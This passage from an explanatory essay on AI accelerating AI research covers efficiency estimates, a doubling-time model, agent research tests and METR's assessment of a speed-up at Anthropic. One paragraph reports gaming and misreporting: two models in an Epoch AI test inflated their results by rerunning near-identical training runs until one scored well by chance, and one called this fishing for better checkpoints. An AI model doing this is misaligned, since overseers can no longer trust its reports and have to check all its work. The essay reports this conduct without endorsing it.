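4. Brains are not the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution could only build brains that worked within the constraints of biology. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this.
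5. The total is 9 to 15, and 12 is the midpoint.

More than half of the total comes from the fourth step, which is also the most speculative. The first step may overstate how efficient people are, because a baby's brain already contains a great deal that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Software can probably improve a lot, but the figure of 12 could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

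The chip production estimate is easier to check. AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could grow about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply around 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or a little over 5 orders of magnitude.

The loops also run at different speeds. Researchers can test a new training method in hours or weeks, but designing and making a new chip usually takes more than a year, and building a chip factory takes several years. People who expect a sudden acceleration therefore expect it to come mainly from software. The chip technology loop has started too, since Novikov and colleagues say that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips.

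### When each doubling makes the next one quicker

A feedback loop doesn't necessarily accelerate. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the one before. Progress accelerates only if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the amount of research needed:

*time for next doubling = time for last doubling × growth in research needed ÷ growth in research capacity*

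Suppose AI does all the research, and can do twice as much of it in a month each time its software's efficiency doubles. The first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how many months each doubling would take under three assumptions about how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Research needed, compared with the last doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
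| 1.5 times as much | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| 2 times as much | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times as much | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 |

If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the arithmetic gives infinitely many doublings within four years. That can't happen, so something would eventually slow progress and produce an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues write that nobody knows at what point this slowdown would begin for AI research. If each doubling needs three times as much research, AI still improves itself, but more and more slowly.

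Past trends give a rough idea of which case is realistic. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year, while spending on AI hardware grew about 2.5-fold. At those rates, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months, and spending grows 1.8-fold in that time. If spending is a fair measure of research effort, each doubling has needed about 1.8 times as much effort as the last, which is just low enough for progress to accelerate.

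But each dollar also bought about 1.5 times as much computing every year. If effort is measured by computing instead of spending, each doubling needed 2.3 times as much effort, and progress would slow down. Other estimates put the efficiency gain at sixfold a year, which suggests that progress would speed up by either measure. None of these calculations includes the researchers, so past trends don't establish whether progress would speed up or slow down.

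The condition also assumes that doubling efficiency doubles the research done, but AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. If a shortage of chips meant that research capacity grew only 1.4-fold with each doubling of efficiency, the 12 months would become 12.9 and then 13.8, even in the most favourable case in the table. More efficient training would ease the shortage by reducing the computing that some experiments need. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* names computing and data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks, and warns that there may be others that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet slowing progress.

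### AI as an AI researcher

AI agents can already improve AI when a program can score the result. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an automated search cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. It also found a method for the later stage of training that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard one. However, the language models that proposed the ideas tended to stop finding better ones early in the search. The 35.9-minute starting point was also fairly easy to beat. By early 2025, people competing on a public leaderboard had cut a similar training run from 45 minutes to under three.

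Inventing a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to match a training technique from a recent paper they had never seen. The technique trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

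Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). People therefore had to check everything, which reduces the time such agents can save. Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did better but still fell short of the original result. This suggests that they also have difficulty carrying out an idea they already know.

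In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

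The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When an AI reviewer criticised their work, they added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the failure. A second attempt at one of the papers, with a different model and different software around it, had nearly all the same problems.

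Both tests compared agents with human research that had succeeded or that people had chosen for its quality, a standard most human projects don't meet. The human researchers also had months to work on their questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The tests are good evidence that agents couldn't replace a strong research team in mid-2026, but they involved only three research problems.

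People who expect acceleration can reasonably reply that AI may not need to invent whole new methods to speed up progress. Genewein and colleagues say that past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many small changes that added up, with only a few breakthroughs. Agents are best at small changes whose effects a program can measure. The models in these tests are also no longer the newest, and Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

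### Signs of a speed-up

The AI companies' own results are a more direct test. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The laboratory's internal index of AI capability had kept rising at a steady rate, although AI was writing most of its production code. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% of all changes in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. The share of such heavily AI-written changes more than doubled without a matching rise in the pace of progress, which fits Amdahl's rule if writing code was never the slowest part.

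On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI) as a major factor in its growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in the previous seven weeks. His statement may be compatible with the October report, because AI can help substantially with each model while the overall pace stays the same if the remaining problems are getting harder. The situation may also have changed since that report. But more frequent releases aren't necessarily bigger improvements, and Kavukcuoglu didn't quantify AI's contribution.

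The strongest evidence for acceleration comes from another company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further.

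Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR saw far more than most outsiders do, and its estimate is newer than the tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues. Those tests don't contradict METR's estimate, because they measured whether agents could do research alone, and agents that fail without supervision may still make a team of human researchers much faster.

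The estimate has already changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take it to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. By this they mean AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. In August, the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

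A speed-up of 1.7 times could be the start of an acceleration or a one-off gain. Suppose engineering made up half of the work of AI research, and AI made that half six times as fast. Research as a whole would then be 1.7 times as fast, and even if engineering took no time at all, it would be only twice as fast. To go further, AI would have to take over the other half, which includes choosing good questions and recognising when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues found agents weak at such work. If AI's contribution has grown well past a factor of two in a year's time and is still growing, a one-off gain in engineering will be a much less likely explanation.

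Better measurements would help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Many of the tasks involved in improving batteries or medicines are like this, so AI could considerably speed up its own development before those technologies improve any faster.
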